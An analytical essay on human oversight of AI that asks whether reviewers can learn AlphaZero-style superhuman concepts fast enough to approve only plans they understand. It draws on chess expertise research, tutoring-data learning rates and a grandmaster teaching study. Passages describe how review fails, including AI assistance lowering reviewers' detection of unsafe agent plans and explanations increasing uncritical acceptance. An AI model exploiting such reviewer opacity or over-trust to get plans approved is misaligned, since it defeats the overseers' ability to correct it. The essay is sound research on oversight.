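# Whether human concept uptake can keep pace with AI capability growth

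## What it means for a reviewer to understand an AI system's plan

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that a person can look at what a system proposes to do and stop it. Some proposals for safe AI also require reviewers, the people who must approve a plan before it is carried out, to understand the plan. Computer programs already outplay the best people at chess and Go. If the best plans of AI systems in more important fields come to depend on ideas that people lack, reviewers will have to learn those ideas or the systems will have to give up those plans. It is not yet known whether people can learn such ideas fast enough.

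AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which it plays White. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook on h5 (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 (Qc1) and begins to regroup its pieces on the far side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king, and the regrouping is slow enough for Black to prepare for it, but by AlphaZero's analysis it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that a grandmaster chose the rook capture as the only way to equalise, so the grandmaster and the program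 disagreed about who stood better as well as about the move.

Suppose a person has to approve Qc1 before AlphaZero may play it. The reviewer sees the move break off a promising attack for no visible gain. The reviewer could easily approve it on AlphaZero's reputation without understanding anything.

### Concepts, uptake and understood plans

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps with some task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their everyday example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks of birds. For their purposes, a unit of knowledge counts as a concept if one person or system can pass it to another, who then does the task better.

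Inside AlphaZero a concept takes a mathematical form. The program's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers (z⁺) and an inferior line (z⁻), and look for a list of weights v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t of the line

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the inferior one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, which implements the requirement that there be "nothing irrelevant".

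Concept uptake is learning a new concept well enough to recognise and apply it in unseen cases. The cases must be unseen because anyone can memorise that the chess move Qc1 is right in one position. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), an essay on learning from large language models (LLMs), proposes a test of this kind. A person predicts whether the machine's concept applies to a new example, and a tester compares the prediction with the machine's own answer. In one illustration, the machine teaches an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23" through examples and quizzes, and the person is then tested on new positions. Schut and colleagues likewise tested chess grandmasters on puzzles they had not seen before.

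A person may pass such a test and still struggle to put the concept into words. This is awkward for a reviewer, who has to give reasons. Schut and colleagues describe the idea behind Qc1 roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

In the same study, a plan is a deliberate sequence of actions based on one or more concepts. A reviewer understands a plan when they have every concept needed to say why it should work and how it could fail. Another of AlphaZero's plans shows why the reviewer needs to know how it could fail. AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3, the square a grandmaster had chosen for it straight away. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the usual count. The sacrifice leaves White better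 if the black pawn is on h6, but losing if it isn't. A reviewer who has the concept knows that the sacrifice depends on that pawn, and would reject it if the pawn were still on h7.

### Three levels of review

The least demanding kind of review is checking that a result is correct, with or without knowing why. For Qc1, a reviewer could use another strong program to evaluate the move, or have AlphaZero play the position out many times and count the wins. This guards against plans that fail and requires almost no chess knowledge. It works less well when the result is known only after the damage is done, or when the flaw doesn't show in the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, because the errors occur at rates and in patterns that such review misses.

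A more careful reviewer follows each step, which catches forbidden actions, gaps and anything the planner has slipped in. Yet a reviewer can play through AlphaZero's line after Qc1, find every move legal and every reply sensible, and still have no idea why Qc1 is better than the rook capture. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) gives a useful scale for classifying the reasons a reviewer has at this point. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app for him. He could verify that the app served its purpose, but the reasons for the programming choices were only legible and contestable to him because he did not know the language or the platform.

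Reading an AI's reasons can even do harm. Lumbroso points to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this, from 35,613 judgements by 416 people on tasks that resemble oversight work. Unaided committees of three correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Committees whose members had help from an AI model correctly judged 81.2% with one form of help and 84.9% with another, though they were more accurate on safe plans. The raters with help may simply have been more willing to approve plans, but the comparison was observational, so the help need not have caused the drop.

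The most demanding standard of understanding requires a reviewer to have the concepts that explain why the plan works. Lumbroso's test for a record of a decision is whether a second reader can use it to predict what the system would do if the circumstances changed, and that test applies well here. A reviewer who has the concept behind Qc1, unlike someone who has only followed the moves, should be able to say whether the queen would still go to c1 if Black's pieces already guarded the far side of the board.

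This protects against two failures that the lighter reviews let through. One is a plan whose conditions no longer hold, like the queen sacrifice without the pawn on h6. The other is a plan that is correct at every step but aimed at the wrong goal. In mathematics, for example, a proof-checking program would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, warns that if a society lacks people who understand the subject, fewer people will notice when a proof is incomplete, or when a formalization (a translation of a problem into a language that a computer can check) states the wrong question.

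Reviewers arguably don't need to understand the concepts behind every plan. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. On that view, people need to judge only the authority's track record, not follow its reasoning, so a chess reviewer should approve Qc1 on the strength of the AI system's record. But Rost notes that Raz limits the argument to settings where people can still assess the authority's performance for themselves. Chess is such a setting because there are many comparable games, each with an undisputed result. A plan to build a factory or develop a drug may produce only one result, years later. Requiring reviewers to understand a plan's concepts is therefore most reasonable when plans are rare, hard to reverse and hard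 to score, and somewhat excessive when they are none of these.

### The rule that only understood plans pass

This kind of review requires a plan to exist before anyone acts on it. Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford proposes an arrangement that meets this requirement, which he calls an open agency. Some AI systems produce alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. The companion essay *Role Architectures* says that "choice is a human function", with AI systems supplying evaluation and explanation, and that the plan proceeds in small steps that people can revise. Because different systems plan and execute in an open agency, the plan has to be written down in some form, whereas a single system that did both might never disclose its plan.

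People may not be able to follow a plan even when it is written down. The instruction "Queen to c1" is all a program needs to execute the move, but a human reviewer can't tell from it why the move was chosen. Drexler allows for this by requiring that the executing systems be able to interpret the plan as actions, while people may be able to interpret it "with caveats". His remedy, in a footnote, is that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

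The rule that only understood plans pass turns that advice into a requirement. No plan reaches the executing system unless a reviewer has the concepts behind it. This is stricter than what Drexler asks for, since he lets AI critics do part of the review and relies on small, reversible steps to limit the damage from mistakes. Under the strict rule, a reviewer who lacks the concept behind Qc1 has to reject it, White captures with the rook, and the advantage is lost. The restriction cost is the difference in results between the best available plan and the best plan a reviewer understands.

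### Where the rule bites

Schut and colleagues describe two overlapping sets. H contains the concepts and knowledge that humans have, along with the abilities these give them, and M contains the machine's equivalent. M∩H is what they share, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only the machine has. They cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol as an example of M−H. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

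Humans and AI systems share many concepts, at least in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network with good accuracy, although the program never saw a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed picture in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy drops to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. The drop shows that human concepts become harder to find in the deeper layers, but it does not show that teachable new ones have replaced them.

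Schut and colleagues provide more direct evidence for M−H. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent dimensions each collection spanned, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions spanned almost the same number of dimensions (728 and 730), so a wider variety of positions does not explain the gap. The differences of about 5% and 3% are a poor measure of how much the extra concepts matter to results, since missing one concept is enough to lose the advantage in the Qc1 position.

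Let C(p) be the set of concepts that a plan p depends on. Under the rule, the plan passes when C(p) ⊆ H, that is, when the reviewer has all of those concepts. A brilliant plan can therefore pass if all its ideas are familiar, while a modest plan fails if it needs a single concept from M−H. H has to mean the particular reviewer's knowledge, which is smaller than humanity's, so the rule can block a plan that someone else would understand perfectly well.

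When a reviewer blocks a plan they can't understand, whether it stays blocked depends on why they can't understand it. Rost separates opacity that comes from a lack of tools for looking inside a system from reasoning that people could not follow even with those tools. Better tools help with the first kind, but a system limited to reasoning that humans can comprehend would lose any advantage that depends on the second. Schut and colleagues work on the hypothesis that people can learn at least some of M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack.

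### Which advantages call for learning

A machine can outperform people without having any concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have.

Schut and colleagues point out that nobody can transfer a machine's computing capacity to a person, but people can be taught ideas that the machine found by using it. Suppose a move is best only because every alternative fails somewhere in a huge tree of variations. The reviewer may know every concept involved and lack only the time to go through the tree. Another program can check the calculation, and there is no reason for the rule to block the move.

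New reasoning over familiar ideas still requires learning. Strong players know about provoking a weakness and about queen sacrifices, but the grandmaster missed that the first could prepare the second for a long-term gain. Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely because it formed its own links between them. If so, the reviewer needs to learn the link. Wholly new knowledge requires learning the idea itself, which is presumably harder. The distinction is not sharp, and Schut and colleagues call both kinds superhuman knowledge.

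### Two rates and two ways to fall behind

How well the rule works over time depends on how fast reviewers learn new concepts and how fast the best plans come to require concepts that reviewers lack. The second rate is hard to observe directly. The closest thing that researchers regularly measure is the growth of AI capability, which includes gains from computing power that don't require reviewers to learn anything new.

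Reviewers can fall behind in two ways, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists both among the obstacles to oversight. AI agents work at superhuman speed and scale, so there may be too many plans to read. People also have a limited understanding of how the agents reason, so a plan may depend on concepts that its reader does not have. Both problems can occur together, as Shi and colleagues suggest when they describe outputs growing longer and more complex with every model generation, but they need different remedies. More reviewers or more hours can work through a backlog. Concept uptake concerns the second problem, in which a reviewer with a free afternoon and only the chess move Qc1 to consider may still be unable to approve it.

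## How fast people learn the concepts of a field

Whether a reviewer can learn the idea behind Qc1 in a free afternoon depends on what the reviewer already knows and how quickly people add to that kind of knowledge. Psychologists have studied expert knowledge most closely in chess, but the best measurements of learning speed come from school and college courses. Researchers in the two fields count different things, so comparing their figures carelessly can produce an estimate that is off by a factor of ten or more.

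### How practice turns pieces into plans

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for very few items. The classic estimate is seven, give or take two, which *Functional cerebral reorganization* (Guida, Gobet and Nicolas, 2013) calls optimistic. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) puts the figure at about five. A middle-game chess position has around 25 pieces, so a beginner who treats each piece as a separate item runs out of room after the first few.

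Practice lets people hold more in working memory within this limit by changing what counts as an item. A novice who keeps meeting the same elements together binds them into a chunk and stores it in long-term memory. In an example from Guida and colleagues, anyone who knows the FBI can hold the letters f, b and i as one item instead of three. A chess player can do the same with a castled king, its rook and the pawns in front of it. Chase and Simon reasoned that a master who remembers 20 or more pieces using about five places in working memory must have four or five pieces in each chunk.

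Chunks of that size don't explain everything experts can do. A distracting task should erase chunks held in working memory, yet in several experiments such tasks barely affected what experts remembered. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and the experts recalled more pieces than the original chunking theory predicts. They explain this with template theory, in which a chunk that a player uses often grows into a template, a larger structure with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A template for a familiar opening might have the usual pawn formation as its core and a slot for the square of one bishop. Because the template is already in long-term memory, filling a slot stores the new detail there within seconds, so the expert appears to have a larger working memory than other people.

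Finally, recognizing a familiar pattern gives a master a candidate plan before any calculation. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) explains that some chunks are linked to useful information, such as the kinds of move that tend to work in a given type of position. This fits an early finding by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. However, later studies found that stronger players do search further when the position is complex and they have time to think.

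A reviewer with the right templates could see quickly what a plan is for. But Chassy and Gobet note that people can't consciously inspect their chunks or templates, which helps explain why a reviewer can have a concept and struggle to put it into words. Reviewers who rely on recognition also tend to favour the familiar plan. Every strong player knows the pattern of a weakened king with heavy pieces nearby and associates it with attacking, which may be why most players would pass over Qc1.

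### Five seconds at the board

The main evidence for chunks comes from an experiment that Chase and Simon ran with just three people: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master remembered real positions well because they contained patterns he knew, not because his memory was better in general.

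To find where each chunk began and ended, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player put down after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so the researchers treated a longer pause as the start of a new chunk. They used the same two-second boundary to divide what the players recalled from memory into chunks.

That experiment tested only three people, a small basis for a theory. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) repeated it with 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They identified chunks by looking for pieces that a person recalled together on two successive attempts, a method that doesn't depend on timing. The players' chunks differed from the non-players' on almost every measure,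 and the largest chunks of higher-rated players were bigger than those of lower-rated players. The result carries some extra weight because Ericsson had helped to develop the main rival to template theory. No masters took part, though, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest players.

Later research has corrected the result for random positions. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes a computer model of chess memory which predicted that experts would do slightly better than weaker players even on random boards, because someone with more chunks in memory is more likely to find one by chance. A meta-analysis and new experiments confirmed the prediction. The correction supports the chunking account, since the other explanations for experts' superior memory of real games don't predict an advantage on random boards.

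### How much a chess master knows

In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin made the first serious estimate of how many patterns, or chunks, a chess master has in memory. They simulated the recall task on a computer and calculated how many chunks a player would need to remember positions as well as a master. Chassy and Gobet report their answer as 10,000 to 100,000, and a later estimate by Gobet and Simon as high as 300,000. The estimates vary thirtyfold because the method is indirect, and the totals depend on how the simulation stores and retrieves patterns.

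For a more direct measure, Chassy and Gobet studied chess openings, the move sequences that players memorise for the start of a game. They took 76,562 games from 2008, by players ranging from average club level to master, and used a commercial chess program to find where one player first left the known sequences. They assumed that this player knew the sequence up to that point. Masters left the known sequences after 18 moves on average, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and the weakest group after about 14.

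The number of moves a player must memorise to reach that depth depends on how many replies the opponent might choose. If the player prepares one answer to each of three possible replies every time, the number of lines triples with each reply and reaches 3⁹, or 19,683, after nine. Adding up all the moves in the tree, for games with White and with Black, gives 98,410, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 100,000 opening moves. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of three replies, since with two the total is only 3,577. Chassy and Gobet prefer the larger figure, partly because computers have shown that many replies players once dismissed are playable. As a check, they used the recorded games of two strong masters to estimate that each had memorised about 30,000 moves, which makes 100,000 moves of opening theory seem plausible.

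Most of this knowledge would not count as concepts in the sense used here, since a memorised opening move applies in only one position. Chassy and Gobet similarly distinguish single-use knowledge, like opening moves, from knowledge with many uses, like strategic principles.

Their figures also show that players must memorise more moves for each successive gain in skill. Each step up the four skill levels adds only a little over one move of depth, but because the tree keeps branching, going from strong amateur to candidate master takes about 26,000 more memorised moves, and going from there to master takes about another 39,000. People who learn at a steady rate will therefore improve more and more slowly, at least in this part of chess.

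### The best measured learning rate

Chess research has estimated how much an expert knows, but not how long it takes to learn one useful idea. Educational researchers have come closer to measuring this by using records from teaching software. The software logs every attempt at every exercise, and its designers label each exercise with the knowledge component it requires, such as finding the area of a circle.

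The largest analysis of this kind is a 2023 study by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues, which Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe and re-examine. Koedinger and colleagues collected 27 datasets with 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computer science. They modelled the probability p that student i answers an exercise on component k correctly at the first try, after T earlier opportunities to practise that component:

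ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at 50% accuracy, about 0.62 at 65% and about 1.39 at 80%. The first bracket is the starting point, which combines the typical student's level (θ) with adjustments for the individual student (θᵢ) and the component's difficulty (βₖ). The second bracket is the learning rate, which combines a typical rate (δ) with adjustments for the student (δᵢ) and the component (γₖ). In the model, each opportunity adds the same amount to the log-odds, however many came before.

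In the median dataset, the typical student began at about 65% accuracy and gained 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, so the first exercise raised accuracy to roughly 67%. Koedinger and colleagues report that the typical student needed about 7.2 opportunities to reach 80%, which they treat as mastery.

Using the two medians alone, the distance from 65% to 80% is 0.77 log-odds, and dividing it by 0.09 gives about 8.5 opportunities rather than 7.24. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since a start of 65.5% and a rate of 0.095 would still give 7.8. The likely reason is that 7.24 is the median of the number of opportunities needed in each dataset, and the median of a set of ratios is generally not the ratio of the medians. For example, if students in three datasets have to gain 0.9, 0.77 and 0.3 log-odds and learn at rates of 0.15, 0.09 and 0.05, they need 6, 8.6 and 6 opportunities. The median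 is 6, but dividing the median distance by the median rate gives 8.6. Most of the real datasets fall between 5 and 15 opportunities, so either figure will do for a rough estimate.

Koedinger and colleagues found that students differed a great deal in how much they knew at the start but very little in how fast they improved, which they called an astonishing regularity. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the same percentiles for learning rate needed 8 and 7.

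*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) tested this on more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by the company that employs all three authors. It too found small differences between students. But the average rates in its six topics ran from 0.16 to 0.48 log-odds per opportunity, well above 0.09. The number of opportunities needed also depends heavily on the topic. The paper's coefficients imply that the typical student would need about eight opportunities to reach 80% accuracy on the areas of composite figures and none on the parts of quadrilaterals, where accuracy starts at about 84%, though the estimates of the starting points are imprecise.

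Lee and colleagues question the regularity. Some students in the data practised a component a handful of times and others several hundred times, yet the model fits a straight line to each. When Lee and colleagues refitted it using only each student's first ten attempts at a component, the median learning rate rose from 0.088 to 0.126, and the estimated spread between students rose by 118% in the median dataset. In all nine datasets where they could separate short practice sequences from long ones, the short ones gave a higher rate and a wider spread. One reason may be that people learn fastest at the beginning, so a line through the early attempts is steeper. Another may be that many tutoring programs move students on once they succeed, which leaves the long sequences to those who are struggling. Lee and colleagues argue that the published figure depends on which attempts are included, but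 they do not claim to know how much students differ.

Skycak, a teacher, objects in *Critique of Paper* that students get a lesson before they start practising, and the model counts what they learn from it as starting knowledge. He compares a student who starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions with one who starts at 55% and needs 13 to reach the same level. The model gives both nearly the same learning rate, though most people would say the first student learned faster. The objection is sound, and it matters for reviewers because what counts is the total time from first explanation to competent use. Skycak also claims that students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast as those at the 25th, but this does not fit the 8 and 7 opportunities that Lee and colleagues report.

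### Concepts per year

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how many concepts a reviewer could learn in a year. Suppose that a reviewer studies for 1,000 hours a year, about half of a full-time job, and that each new concept takes seven practice opportunities, as a typical school-level knowledge component does. If an opportunity lasts ten minutes, a concept takes 70 minutes and the reviewer learns about 860 a year. If it lasts an hour, as it might when each exercise means working through a complicated plan, the reviewer learns about 140. Only the number of opportunities comes from data; the study hours and the length of an opportunity are assumptions. The estimate also assumes that 80% accuracy is good enough, that the reviewer forgets nothing and that the reviewer already knows the prerequisites.

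The table below varies the number of opportunities and keeps the 1,000 hours.

| Assumption | Opportunities per concept | Concepts a year at ten minutes each | Concepts a year at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published median | 7 | 860 | 140 |
| Arithmetic on the two medians | 8.5 | 710 | 120 |
| Higher rate from the first ten attempts only | 6.1 | 980 | 160 |
| Reviewer with a weak starting point | 13 | 460 | 77 |
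| Target of 95% accuracy instead of 80% | 26 | 230 | 38 |
| Concept that people learn slowly | 32 | 190 | 31 |

The dispute over the average learning rate affects the total by less than a fifth in either direction. The accuracy target matters much more. Being right 80% of the time may be tolerable in a geometry lesson, but not for a reviewer approving a plan that nobody can undo. By the same arithmetic on the medians, reaching 95% takes 26 practice opportunities, about three times the 8.5 needed for 80%. This assumes the model's straight line holds up to 95%, and the flattening that Lee and colleagues describe suggests it would take longer.

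The last row reflects a result that received less attention than the similarity in students' learning rates. Rates differed about seven times as much between knowledge components as between students. If they are spread evenly around the typical rate, a component at the 25th percentile of learning rate would take about 32 opportunities and one at the 75th percentile about 5. At least in the original analysis, learning time therefore depends far more on the component than on the student.

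Forgetting reduces these totals. Skycak recalls above-average students who could consistently solve a type of problem but had almost entirely forgotten how a week or two later, though that is one teacher's memory. The best source for a measured rate is probably Eugène Custers's 2010 review of retention in medical and general education. He concludes that students retain roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what they learned after one year and slightly less than half after two. Keeping 70% each year fits both figures. A reviewer who learns 860 concepts a year and keeps 70% of the stock each year would know about 1,460 after two years instead of 1,720. The total would level off near 2,900, when the reviewer forgets as many concepts each year as they learn. At 140 concepts a year, it would level off near 470.

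People retain what they use, so a reviewer who meets the same concepts every week should do better than this. Concepts that rarely come up need refreshing. If one ten-minute exercise a year were enough to keep a concept fresh, refreshing 6,000 concepts would take all 1,000 hours and leave no time to learn new ones.

Learning missing groundwork also takes time. If every new concept depends on three others that the reviewer also lacks, the yearly figures fall to about 215 and 36. Those figures are too pessimistic over a long period, because new concepts in the same field share much of their groundwork, which the reviewer has to learn only once. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions with an online college chemistry course, students with weaker mathematics started lower on math-heavy topics but then improved at nearly the same rate as everyone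 else. A reviewer from outside the field might therefore need more practice on each concept because they start with less knowledge, even if they learn as quickly as others.

### Why experts take so long to train

Someone learning 860 concepts a year would still take years to become an expert, partly because experts need far more than concepts. A chess master who studied 1,000 hours a year for ten years would have learned one to ten chunks an hour to reach 10,000 to 100,000, or 30 an hour to reach 300,000. The reviewer in the example learns less than one concept an hour. Players learn chunks faster because each is only a small pattern, and they pick up many without trying while playing and studying.

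Deliberate practice was long the best-known explanation of expertise. It means training designed to improve a particular part of someone's performance, with feedback and repetition. Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued for it in a 1993 study of violinists at a Berlin music academy. The best violinists had practised an average of about 10,000 hours by age 20. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the available studies and found a smaller role for practice. It accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

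Those percentages describe why some people perform better than others. They don't mean that anyone becomes a master or a surgeon without practice, and the low figure for professions may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring job performance. But the percentages do suggest that two reviewers who train for the same number of hours could end up with very different levels of skill. Chassy and Gobet cite similar evidence from chess, a study of Argentine players in which some took eight times as long as others to reach master level. This seems to conflict with the finding that students learn at similar rates, but both can be right. Small differences in learning rate could add up over the tens of thousands of items a master needs, yet barely show in a few exercises on one component.

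Professional training is also slow. A doctor in the United States usually spends four years in medical school after a first degree and then three to seven years as a resident, and a science doctorate commonly takes five or six years. At 1,000 hours a year, seven years would be enough to learn about 6,000 concepts at the faster rate or 1,000 at the slower one, before any forgetting. The length of training is a poor measure of the time needed to learn that many concepts, because trainees also treat patients, run experiments and wait for results, and because medical schools and universities set course lengths for reasons that have little to do with learning rates.

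For oversight, the years of training are roughly the time it takes to produce a new reviewer. An experienced reviewer already has most of the groundwork for learning one unfamiliar idea, so the hours in the example are a better guide to how long that takes.

### Concepts that nobody has taught before

All of these rates come from material that teachers already understood. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger's co-author Paulo Carvalho explains that the data come from systems that "create favorable conditions for learning", in which students answer questions and get immediate feedback. Somebody had divided each subject into components, written the lessons and prepared exercises with known answers. None of this exists for an idea that an AI system has just found. Nobody knows whether the idea behind Qc1 is one component or a dozen, and a dozen would take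 twelve times as long to learn.

The typical student in Koedinger's data also answered 65% of questions correctly on the first attempt, thanks to earlier lessons and related knowledge. A reviewer facing an unfamiliar concept might start much lower. Starting from 10% accuracy and improving at the same 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, the reviewer would need about 40 opportunities to reach 80%, which would cut the yearly totals to about 150 and 25. The rate of improvement might also differ.

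Practice doesn't always lead to mastery, even in a classroom. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* follows pupils in Chinese schools as they repeatedly practise the same pitches. They began at 65.6% correct, almost exactly where Koedinger's typical student started, and had reached 70.4% by the fifth attempt. By the thirtieth they had reached only 72.7%, far less than the first five attempts would have suggested, and some of that late gain may have come from weaker pupils dropping out.

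Getting feedback may be an even bigger obstacle outside the classroom. Chess is a favourable case because a program can produce thousands of positions in which a new idea applies and mark the reviewer's answers immediately. Someone reviewing a factory plan might have only a handful of similar past projects to learn from, and could run out of exercises long before running out of study time.

Reviewers also have advantages over the students in these datasets. They would be specialists learning within their own field, with templates into which they can quickly fit new details. The new idea may also be an unfamiliar link between things they already know, which Schut and colleagues suspect is often true of AlphaZero's play. Reviewers might learn such a link from a few good examples, but an idea that depends on several others they lack could take them months. We can't determine from school data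 which case is more typical of the concepts behind superhuman plans, because schools have never taught such concepts.

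## What experts have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess programs overtook the best human players around the turn of the century, and Go programs did so in 2016. Anyone can now run, for almost nothing, a program that plays better than the world champion, and players have tried for years to learn ideas from these programs that no human player had. The most direct test of what people can learn from them is the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues, which covers only four players. The records of professional chess and Go cover far more people but show less about what each of them learned.

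### How the researchers found concepts to teach

Schut and colleagues looked for each concept as a sparse list of weights that separates AlphaZero's preferred line of play from an inferior one. AlphaZero's search produces many inferior lines, so they also required the weights to separate the preferred line from some that branch off a move or more later. A list that satisfies more constraints is less likely to be noise or a mixture of several ideas.

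The researchers wanted advanced ideas, so they looked for positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the scale predicts an average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 75-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%, so the stronger version had only a modest advantage. AlphaZero presumably learned anything unique to that version late in training.

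Many of the resulting vectors were useless or applied to a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. Choosing students in this way removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

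A second filter removed concepts that human games already contain. Using the grandmasters' and AlphaZero's games whose dimensions they had counted, the researchers extracted the main directions in which each collection varied, uʰ for the human games and uᵃ for AlphaZero's. They then measured how well k directions from each collection could reproduce the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

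The two terms are the errors left after the best fit with human directions and with AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

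The novelty filter can only detect what is missing from recorded games. A grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get to play it, or might work it out during a game without ever having seen it. Both possibilities matter for the human study because the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four participants had all held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 positions, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried to solve a new set. According to the preprint, each test took about two hours and the teaching in between took about one. Schut and colleagues gave no verbal explanations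 and never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept, so the players had to work out the common idea from the moves.

The preprint reports the results as percentages, which make the study look larger than it was. The journal version gives the number of puzzles in which each player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
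| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version counts 15 puzzles but still reports the old gain of 6 percentage points, although the new count makes it 9. By either count, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

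All four players improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the score rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could easily be chance. The player with the lowest starting score gained the most, and the player with the highest gained the least. Luck in the first test would produce the same pattern, since someone who has an unlucky round will usually do better in the next.

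Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit their own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The split with the least spread is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published standard error. This is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker than the article suggests.

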